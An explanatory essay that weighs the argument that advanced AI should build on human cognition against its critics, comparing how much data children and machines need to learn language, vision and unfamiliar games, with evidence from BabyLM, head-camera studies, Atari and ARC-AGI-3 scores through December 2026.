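# Evolution, human learning speed and the case for building on human cognition

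## The argument and its counterargument

A seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed far more driving data than any person ever sees. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this comparison for years. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) reported an early version, and in *World Models* (2026) LeCun still presents it as a sign that current AI lacks something that people and animals have.

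The comparison bears on how to build advanced intelligence. One view holds that natural selection took great resources to produce the human ability to learn quickly, so any more advanced intelligence should build on human cognition rather than replace it. The opposing view holds that evolution solved a different problem under constraints that machines do not share, so the human brain may be a poor model for a machine. The dispute draws on machine learning, evolutionary biology, neuroscience and the philosophy of human enhancement, and uses some ordinary words in technical senses.

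### The terms of the dispute

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common over generations if they help individuals leave more offspring. It changes a population's genomes, the DNA that parents pass on. Lifetime learning changes one individual's brain through experience. Children don't inherit those changes, so a rally driver's child still needs driving lessons. Selection slowly shapes a learner, which then learns quickly within its own life. Engineers call the slow process the outer loop and the faster one inside it the inner loop.

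A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before it sees the task's data. It can be knowledge, built-in structure, or a preference for some hypotheses over others, and researchers also call it an inductive bias. A prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a learner must find the one correct rule among about a million, and each observation rules out half of the remaining candidates. It needs 20 observations. A learner that uses the same method but already knows the rule is one of eight needs three.

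Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, offers it as one definition of intelligence. LeCun similarly defines intelligence as the ability to handle new tasks with little or no prior training. But the eight-rule learner above looks almost seven times as efficient as its rival only because of what it knew at the start. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this reason that sample efficiency has no clear meaning until someone specifies the learner's priors.

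The machines discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, or weights, that training tunes step by step. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model predicts text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, a rule gives the outcome a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to language models after pre-training, mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer.

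### The argument in four premises

No single author sets out the whole argument. It is a reconstruction, which joins claims that different people have made for different purposes.

1. People learn from far less experience than today's machines do.
2. They can do so because natural selection gave them the means.
3. Those means are costly to find again.
4. Where a working solution exists and is costly to find again, it is wiser to build on it than to start afresh.

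The conclusion is that advanced intelligence should build on human cognition rather than replace it.

LeCun and Patel both defend the first premise. Patel bases his case on the total amount of data and on how much teaching a model needs for each new skill after pre-training. He says the companies that train models hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write worked examples and marking schemes, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

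Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, states the second premise most clearly in his interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. That is too little time to learn to run by trial and error, so the ability must come from evolution. He suspects that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing.

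*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* supplies the third premise. It describes the drives people inherit as the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, in which each organism's whole life served as one trial, and argues that an engineer who wants comparable machinery will have to put resources into some substitute for that process. The resources that matter here are the ones the engineer would still need. The amount selection used is not a reason for anything by itself, since a long and wasteful search may end in something an engineer could write down in an afternoon.

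The best philosophical source for the fourth premise is work on medicine. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask how anyone could hope to improve the human body when doctors barely know how to repair it. Part of their answer is that adjusting a working system takes far less skill than creating one. For example, fitting a car with new wheels is much easier than designing and building a car.

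None of these people draws the conclusion, so the argument has to rest on its premises and not on the authority of those who supplied them. LeCun says there is no question that machines will eventually surpass humans. The LessWrong post uses how much work evolution did to argue that advanced AI will need a great deal of computing power, and Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about interventions such as drugs that improve memory.

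### Where the objections fall

Critics of the first premise say the driving comparison is unfair because the teenager comes to the first lesson with about seventeen years of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. The LessWrong post treats the driving lessons as a brief last stage of training after roughly two decades of pre-training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post discusses, replied in a comment that a gap remains even when this earlier experience is counted. He wrote that no known algorithm could spend eighteen years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive a real car in thirty hours.

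The first premise also depends on what counts as experience. A child learns from far fewer words than a language model does, but according to LeCun's lecture, a four-year-old has taken in more bytes of raw sensory data than the model gets from its text. The premise can't be tested until someone specifies which data and which task it refers to.

The second premise leaves open what evolution passed down. Patel points out that the human genome is about three gigabytes, while the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so the genome cannot hold a ready-trained brain. He thinks evolution found something like good settings and good goals for a learner, and that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within each life. On this view, the premise still holds, but in a weaker form. If people inherit a compact recipe for learning, it may be easier to rediscover than a vast store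 of knowledge would be.

That is one reason to doubt the third premise, and there are others. Engineers do not have to search blindly, as selection does. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* allows that some inherited drives, such as curiosity, may be compact enough to rediscover, though it expects the more idiosyncratic ones to take substantial computation. Karpathy says that nobody in his field is going to rerun evolution, because he does not know how to do it. He calls pre-training a "crappy evolution" that takes its place, since a network that imitates documents from the internet reaches a starting point with a lot of knowledge and ability already in it. Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way of finding knowledge but hardly any knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pre-training instils both, and that the knowledge may even be holding the networks back.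 If he is right that pre-training instils the ability to find knowledge, it does so with far less computation than repeating evolution's search would take.

The counterargument is against the fourth premise and is compatible with the other three. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, in bodies that were often short of food. Machine designers have different goals and constraints, so a good solution to evolution's problem may be a mediocre solution to theirs. In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) lists slow neurons, metabolic limits and limited memory among the biological features of human thought that a machine need not reproduce, just as aeroplanes need not flap their wings.

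Bostrom and Sandberg's work also supports this side. For any proposed human enhancement, they ask why people have not already evolved that way, and they accept three kinds of answer: the tradeoffs in human traits evolved under conditions that may have changed, people may value things other than reproductive success, or people may have tools that natural selection lacked. All three apply to a computer in a data centre. But Bostrom and Sandberg use them to show how engineers of modest talent can adjust a system that already works. Their reasoning gives much less support to building a mind from scratch, because changed conditions make the old design less suitable without making a new one easier to produce. The fourth premise therefore holds as a claim about difficulty, but is weaker as a claim about which design would ultimately be best.

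Patel also questions whether fast learning is worth preserving at all. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would be impractical to train. But a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning pays off. This works for tasks that are common enough to train for in advance. Patel is less sure it works for jobs that bring problems far from the training data every day, where the human way of learning would stay valuable longest.

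### What "building on human cognition" can mean

The argument's conclusion is ambiguous, because "building on human cognition" could describe at least three quite different activities.

One approach is to build machines that learn the way people do. Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* describes several attempts. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton University, says there that "humans are still the most efficient learners for many tasks" and that understanding how they learn from so little data would help engineers. Brenden Lake of New York University trains networks to learn a new word from a few examples and combine it with others, as a child does. Gerd Gigerenzer, who studies decision-making, wants to give machines the simple rules of thumb that people use under uncertainty, such as relying on the most recent event and ignoring earlier ones.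 LeCun's proposal for machines that learn a model of the world and use it to plan is related to these projects, although he draws on animals as much as people.

Another approach is to extend actual people, or copies of them. Intelligence amplification means using tools, implants, genetics or other methods to increase what people can think and do, instead of building a separate intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as an intervention that improves some part of a person beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity, such as a magnetic sense. Whole brain emulation would go further by running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer, so that the computer would do what that brain did.

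The last is to train machines on what people have written. Karpathy says that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because the systems come from imitating human documents and not from evolution. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues on philosophical grounds that they are derivative. It says that language already contains the results of human perception and thought, such as the idea of a stable object or of one thing being larger than another, and that language models work because they learn and extend those structures. The paper traces the models' failures to the same origin, because they continue patterns in text without the constant correction that people get from experience of the world.

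Of these projects, the four premises best support extending people, because an enhanced person keeps all the evolved learning machinery, whether or not anyone understands it. Copying that machinery requires finding out what it is, so this approach still involves a difficult search, now in the form of research in psychology and neuroscience. The premises support training on text least, because writing records what people have learned but doesn't necessarily capture how they learned it. The language models that inherit most from human writing are also slow learners, which is the problem described in the first premise.

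Still, a language model arguably derives from human cognition, which blurs the contrast in the conclusion. Microsoft calls AI an extension of human intelligence, "not a replacement for it". But a system's origin does not determine its use. Patel says that the leading laboratories have two main aims, to automate office work and to automate AI research. A model that learns from accountants' writing and then takes over their jobs both builds on human cognition and replaces people.

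Some researchers want AI to stop learning from human text altogether. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded the company Oak Lab. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the company's goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Even this approach is not clearly a fresh start. Karpathy describes Sutton's ambition as an attempt to build animals, so such an agent might take nothing from human writing and still copy how living things learn.

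### Capability and the question of replacement

Learning speed bears on capability, that is, on which design will do more, sooner, or with less data. The "should" in the conclusion is engineering advice, meaning that someone who wants to build a capable intelligence at a reasonable cost should start from the one that works.

Whether machines ought to replace people is a separate question. A machine that learned to drive in ten hours would cast doubt on the first premise, and if it learned everything else as quickly, the whole argument would fail. But this would not show that people had lost their claim to a place in the world. Equally, proof that human brains are the best learners possible would show that they are useful to keep, but usefulness is a poor basis for anyone's standing. Bostrom and Sandberg separate the two questions in discussing enhancement. Under their definition, an enhancement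 need not be desirable for the enhanced person or for society, and they note that careful opponents of enhancement avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is".

The argument can support a verdict on replacement only with a moral premise, and people disagree sharply about which one. Banerjee's reasons for human-like machines have little to do with speed: people want AI to be safe, comprehensible and fair, and a machine that reasons in a familiar way may be easier to understand and trust. Sutton told Patel that the arrival of designed minds is one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He said that people can regard such minds as their offspring and take pride in them, or recoil from them as strangers, and that this feels to him like a choice.

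Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter. The Nazis were human, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would hesitate to hand it power. Sutton himself added a condition unrelated to ancestry, that change should be voluntary, not imposed. By that standard, a successor built on human cognition would do wrong if it took over against people's wishes, however quickly it learned.

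## How much data people and machines need to learn language and vision

Language is the best test of the first premise because researchers can count words. Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 32,000 words a day, 11.7 million a year and about 210 million by the age of 18. He puts the training data of the leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had about 50,000 times as much language as the eighteen-year-old, and one trained on 100 trillion has had about 500,000 times as much. Patel describes the difference as "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens. These ratios are slightly too high because many words take up more than one token, but the gap would still be very large after correcting for this.

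### How many words children hear

Patel's hourly rate is fairly high. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023), a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, gives a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech around a child, and Patel's rate works out to almost exactly that. For children who grow up around little talk, he gives about 100,000 a month. Reading adds to the total later, and someone who reads two or three books a week for years could reach 400 million words by age 20.

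| Learner | Words or tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | Frank |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million | Frank |
| Twenty-year-old, low estimate, no reading | 30 million | Frank |
| Twenty-year-old, high estimate, with reading | 400 million | Frank |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 500 billion | Frank |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1 trillion | Frank |
| Leading models now | tens to hundreds of trillions | Patel |

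Based on the models of that time, Frank estimated that a language model learned from up to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more language than a child, and at least three more than even the most literate adults. In the abstract of a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) put the gap between models and children at a minimum of three to four orders of magnitude, and sometimes six. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 11.7 million words a year, that is about a trillion words. Today's largest models train on more than that, so the figure is too low for them.

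All these totals include speech not addressed to the child, and researchers disagree about how much of it a child can use. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence on both sides. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues found in 2019 that the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, direct very little speech to their children, who nevertheless learn the language. But studies of children learning English found that speech addressed to the child matters a good deal and that overheard speech has a limited effect. The totals are about right if children learn a lot from overheard speech. If they don't, Tsimane children manage on far less than the totals suggest, and the gap between people and machines is even wider. Frank's low estimate doesn't settle this, because the study he cites for it recorded North American babies.

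### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, a group of academic and industry researchers has run an annual competition, the BabyLM challenge, to test how well a language model can learn from the number of words a child hears. Entrants train a model on up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares these amounts with what a child hears up to the age of 13. The organisers supply a collection of transcribed talk with children, adult dialogue, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text within the word limit.

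The best-known test, BLiMP, measures grammar using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats on the mat are asleep" and "The cats on the mat is asleep". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs cover 12 areas of English grammar. Individual adults choose the correct sentence nearly 90% of the time, and the pooled answers of 20 adults were right 96% of the time. Other tests cover comprehension, basic knowledge of the world, and keeping track of which objects are in which box. In 2025 the organisers added measures of how closely a model resembles people, such as whether readers slow down on the words the model predicts poorly.

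Grammar scores have been good from the start. Bazin and colleagues report that the winning design of 2023 scored 80% when trained on only 10 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. It is trained both to predict the next word, as most language models are, and to fill in blanks using the words on both sides.

Progress then slowed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the smaller track, the winner beat the baseline by one point.

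The only 2026 results so far are leaderboard scores, because the organisers hold their workshop in late October. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on 6 May, before entries closed, was 80.75%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) uses the 21 July leaderboard to compare three models trained on 10 million words each. They scored between 65% and 72% on BLiMP and about 50% on world knowledge, the score expected from guessing.

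Judged on BLiMP alone, the first premise looks weak. A model trained on 100 million words scores within about four points of an individual adult, and Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 models did about as well as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models do not seem to need web-sized data to learn most of what BLiMP measures.

The weakness shows in constructions that are rare in everyday talk. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that followed the simpler rule "move the first auxiliary verb" would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Children hear few sentences that would rule out the simpler rule, and linguists have long argued over how children avoid it. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz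 describe children's ability to become fluent after so little exposure as the central mystery of language learning.

Small language models have not solved this problem. Bazin and colleagues describe a set of tests built around such constructions. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and barely beat chance on forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words did not help with questions. Networks trained on transcripts of talk with children also did not learn to favor the correct rule. The review concludes that consistently good grammar still takes "inhuman amounts of data", but adds that this doesn't prove children have inborn grammar, only that current models have not shown that a learner can do without it.

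The models' weaknesses go beyond grammar. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the 2025 entries with written instructions, but found that models trained on so little data could not reliably learn a task that way. They had to train each model further on examples of every task, using up to 10,000 examples for the larger tasks. Frank contrasts this with a child who can play a new board game after hearing the rules at school. Models trained on 100 million words also did not come close to children in a study of the unspoken rules of conversation, such as saying what is relevant. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that, according to Frank, toddlers start to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million.

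Some of the rules also favour the machines. A model may go through its text about ten times, and before 2025 the number of passes was unlimited. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, concede that children do not repeat their experience in this way, although they say memory may have some of the same effect. Entrants also choose their own text. Only about 10% of the training data for GPT-BERT's winning entry was talk with children. Two thirds came from educational web pages and from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. A model that learns from Cosmopedia gets some benefit from all the text the larger model was trained on, none of which counts towards the data limit.

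However, GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children. Either children have different priors, or they use information that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking to them.

### Learning from a child's point of view

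Transcripts leave out everything a child sees, but cameras on children's heads can record some of it. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's camera. The network received individual frames with a transcript of what people were saying at that moment, and learned to associate the two. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* puts the speech at around 250,000 words, which must include repeats and is about eight days' worth at Patel's rate. Vong stressed that the network was generic, with nothing built in about how language works, yet it learned to link some words to the objects they name. So at least that much of early word learning is possible from a child's own experience, without special machinery for language.

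*EgoBabyVLM* (2026), a later project, tried to go further and had much less success. Lin, Rust and colleagues trained two common kinds of vision-language model, a network that handles pictures and text together, on BabyView, which contains 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. CLIP+ learns to tell matching pairs of pictures and sentences from mismatched ones, and LLaVA learns to write the sentence that goes with a picture. Neither could use outside data, not even through a ready-made component for recognising images.

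The test had about 3,700 trials on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. In each trial the model had to tell a correct match between words and picture from an incorrect one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers drew the test words from each model's own training data, so that no model would fail simply because a word was new to it.

They suspected that the difficulty arose because people rarely talk about what a child is looking at. To measure this, they used an existing network to score how well each sentence fitted its picture, then shuffled the sentences and scored them again. They defined alignment as the distance between the two sets of scores (the Jensen-Shannon divergence), which runs from 0, where the real pairs fit no better than random ones, to 1. They then trained the same two models on other collections of roughly the same size.

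| Training data | Alignment | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Models that other developers had trained on large web collections scored between 79% and 93% on the test, while the models trained on children's footage scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

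In a further experiment that supports the explanation, Lin and colleagues deliberately gave some of the captioned photographs the wrong captions. CLIP+ still scored 64.6% with half the captions wrong and 61.2% with three quarters wrong. It fell to chance only when every caption was wrong. So these models tolerate a lot of noise, but a child's surroundings are noisier than that. When someone says "we'll go and see Grandma later", nothing in view matches the words. Children learn anyway, perhaps by following a speaker's gaze or remembering what happened a few minutes ago. Lin and colleagues list both among the things their models lack.

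This result comes from only 863 hours of footage, about a tenth of a two-year-old's experience, since a child who is awake 12 hours a day has had almost 9,000 waking hours by that age. More footage might help, though training on the captioned photographs gave better results with a collection that was no larger. The published comparisons are also with chance and with web-trained models, not with toddlers taking the same test. It seems very likely that a two-year-old would beat 53.6% on words from her own home, but that is an inference from what is known about children.

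The two studies are also hard to reconcile fully. Vong's network learned some words from a fourteenth as much footage, while CLIP+ with BabyView scored only 53.4% on nouns and adjectives alone. The EgoBabyVLM test deliberately includes rare words, which probably explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Vong's footage came from one home, where the same cup and cat appear repeatedly, whereas BabyView mixes 31 children's surroundings. Vong and Lake have since raised questions about how robust and general such learning is.

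### What the senses add

The usual objection to the word count is that children take in far more than words. Patel estimates that a person would reach tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if all the sights, sounds and other sensations of childhood were included. If the total is 10 to 100 billion, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has had 100 to 10,000 times as much data. LeCun compares raw bytes instead, and by his count a four-year-old has taken in more data than a language model. These conversions are very rough, because nobody knows how many tokens a second of vision is equivalent to.

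Patel replies that blind and deaf people lack much of this data and are as intelligent as anyone else. Blindness is the better example because, by any plausible count, most sensory data comes in through the eyes. If the sheer amount of data were what made people learn language quickly, people blind from birth should be badly handicapped as learners, and they aren't. Patel cites no studies here, and blind children may still learn particular things earlier or later than sighted children, but the broad observation is enough to show that the billions of visual tokens are not essential.

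Patel says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words yet become fully intelligent adults, but signing is also language, and a deaf child with fluent signing parents may get as much conversation as a hearing child. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom do not sign. A child who can neither follow speech nor learn a sign language early often has lasting difficulties with language, and sometimes with other kinds of thinking.

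This caveat limits Patel's claim about how little language is enough, but it also counts against the sensory objection. A deaf child without sign language can still see, touch and move, and so receives nearly all the sensory data that is supposed to explain human learning. That data does not make up for the missing language, but sign language does, even though it adds very little data.

The senses may still be important. A blind child still handles cups, falls over chairs and talks to people who answer. A modest amount of the right experience may teach a child a great deal, and the evidence from blindness can't rule that out. Frank lists sensory experience, social exchange and the head start from evolution as possible reasons for children's efficiency. Some people would also count that head start as training data.

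So far, machines have gained little from images or teacher models when learning language. Choshen and colleagues report that no BabyLM entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry that learned from a teacher model outperformed the text-only ones. Lin and colleagues tested their two networks' language skills before and after training with BabyView's pictures. One network's score fell from 72.4% to 71.4% and the other's from 58.8% to 54.6%. These results are weak evidence about children, since they may only mean that current methods make poor use of pictures. But they do make it harder to argue that machines would learn as fast as children if they had visual input.

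### Whether the comparison is fair

Researchers also test children and models in different ways. Frank points out that models usually face complex reasoning problems, while psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help. This makes the models look worse than they would on a child's test. Some BabyLM tests instead favor the models. On BLiMP, a model only has to rank two sentences, while a person can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical. Models also get thousands of worked examples before a comprehension test, which a child does not need. Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests that developers set for language models despite having read far less than the models have.

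The most serious objection to the ratio of between 50,000 and 500,000 is that it doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. A leading language model can write in dozens of languages, explain tax law and debug computer programs, and no eighteen-year-old can do all of that. Much of the model's training data covered things the eighteen-year-old never learned. The eighteen-year-old can also do things the model can't, such as make a bed, but those skills don't come from the 210 million words.

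The breadth of what models learn cannot explain the whole gap in data, since models also need a great deal of teaching for each new skill after pre-training, as Patel argued. But it is a good reason to compare one skill at a time, and the gap varies enormously between skills. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. GPT-BERT came close to adults on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 100 million words, which is only twice as many, or perhaps twenty times as many if repeated readings count.

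The gap is much bigger for learning a new task from instructions or a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found that the internal mechanisms a network needs for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 40 to 80 times Frank's high estimate for a five-year-old. That is a minimum, because a network with these mechanisms may still be unable to use them for anything a child would find useful. GPT-3, which could do some new tasks from a few examples, was trained on about 8,000 times as much language as the five-year-old had heard. These multiples would be ten times larger on Frank's low estimate.

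## How people and machines learn an unfamiliar environment

In an unfamiliar environment, a learner produces its own data by acting, and any action can waste time or do damage. Someone who rents a flat with an unlabelled boiler has to press buttons to find out how it works, whereas a child learns much of a language from what other people happen to say. A quick learner picks actions that reveal a lot, works out the rules from a few results and then uses them. People who say that humans adapt faster than machines usually mean this kind of learning, and researchers can measure its speed by counting hours of practice or individual moves.

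### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains why intelligence should be measured by speed of learning. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, for example, so a person who plays well must have learned, and whatever let them learn chess would have let them learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same conclusion, because its developers may have written the skill in directly or supplied it through an enormous number of practice games. Chollet says that a developer with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can produce any level of skill. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many kinds of new skills.

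He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the learner already knows, and the learner's priors and experience. If two learners reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less prior knowledge and practised less is more intelligent.

Chollet's definition differs from sample efficiency, which counts only experience, because it also counts prior knowledge against the learner. If people learn quickly because evolution or childhood gave them useful knowledge, part of their speed is not intelligence in Chollet's sense. This doesn't weaken the argument for building on human cognition, since good priors may be part of what natural selection gave people.

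### Atari games

For years, a set of old Atari video games was the standard test of learning by trial and error. In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned to play dozens of them from the screen image and the score. It needed hundreds of hours of play on each game, while the professional tester who provided the human scores had about two hours of practice. The cognitive scientist Pedro Tsividis and colleagues later found that ordinary people learn to play such games reasonably well within minutes.

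EfficientZero, published in 2021, then beat the human tester's scores on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each, and its successors have done better still. It learns to predict what each move will lead to and uses those predictions to test possible moves before making one. This lets it learn more from each minute of play but requires more computation.

EfficientZero is a problem for the first premise, because it started each game with random weights and no earlier learning. But its score is an average across games, and it did worse than people at some of them. Researchers had also spent years adjusting this family of algorithms on the same few dozen games, so the design already reflected some of what they had learned about Atari. Two hours of play is also a long time compared with the minutes people need to get started.

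### What human players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed at a game depends on prior knowledge. For example, a player who sees a ladder expects to be able to climb it and doesn't have to learn this by trial and error. The researchers masked different kinds of visual information in turn and timed people on each version of the game. Players finished the original in about 2 minutes but took more than 20 when some of the familiar information was masked.

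So the players' prior knowledge cut the time they needed by around 90%. The most valuable priors were very general, such as the expectation that objects are what matters on the screen and that things which look alike will behave alike. Prior knowledge may speed up learning by more than tenfold, since players of the altered game still knew that they were playing a game and could still plan as adults do. But a scrambled picture is unpleasant to look at, and some of the delay may have come from confusion or boredom.

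The experiment makes the early Atari comparison look unfair, because the tester had decades of experience with objects before those two hours and the 2015 system had none. It doesn't show that prior knowledge explains all of people's speed. It also doesn't show which priors are innate, since adults have had plenty of time to learn about objects.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet wanted a test that people and machines could take with roughly the same priors. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, released an interactive version in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This version replaces the puzzles with small video games that the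 player can learn only by playing.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing on the screen explains the goal, the shapes or the controls. Depending on the game, the controls may include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

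The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the knowledge that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. This keeps the most general priors that Dubey and colleagues studied and removes specific ones, such as knowing what ladders are for. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that nobody can prepare by studying the public games.

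For each level, the score depends on the number of actions an AI takes (*a*) and the number that the median player took (*h*), counting only people who finished that level:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number, when it could score at most 4%. Using fewer actions than the human baseline earns a limited bonus, which can make up for a slow level in the same game but not for an unfinished one. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an AI that matched people on the first three and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

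Only moves in the game count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore reason for any length of time before each move without losing points.

### How people did

The foundation recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, without instructions, in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. A typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game was eligible only if at least two people completed every level the first time they saw it.

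The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by at least one person, not that a typical person solves them all. Many games had six or more successful players out of ten, which still leaves several who failed. An average visitor to the test centre would score well below 100%, because unfinished levels earn nothing and the baseline excludes everyone who failed. A machine that scores close to 100% has matched the people who succeeded, which is a harder standard than matching the average person.

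### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading companies' best models scored 0.5% or less. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* showed no sign of progress that spring, with OpenAI's model at 0.43% and Anthropic's at 0.18%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.16% by then, which Strands Agents quotes in a post about its own software.

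ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported two results for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. The latest figures are in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December.

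| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.40% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | – | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | – | Strands Agents |
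| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

Different models' scores are comparable only within one column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different tests. On the same test, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

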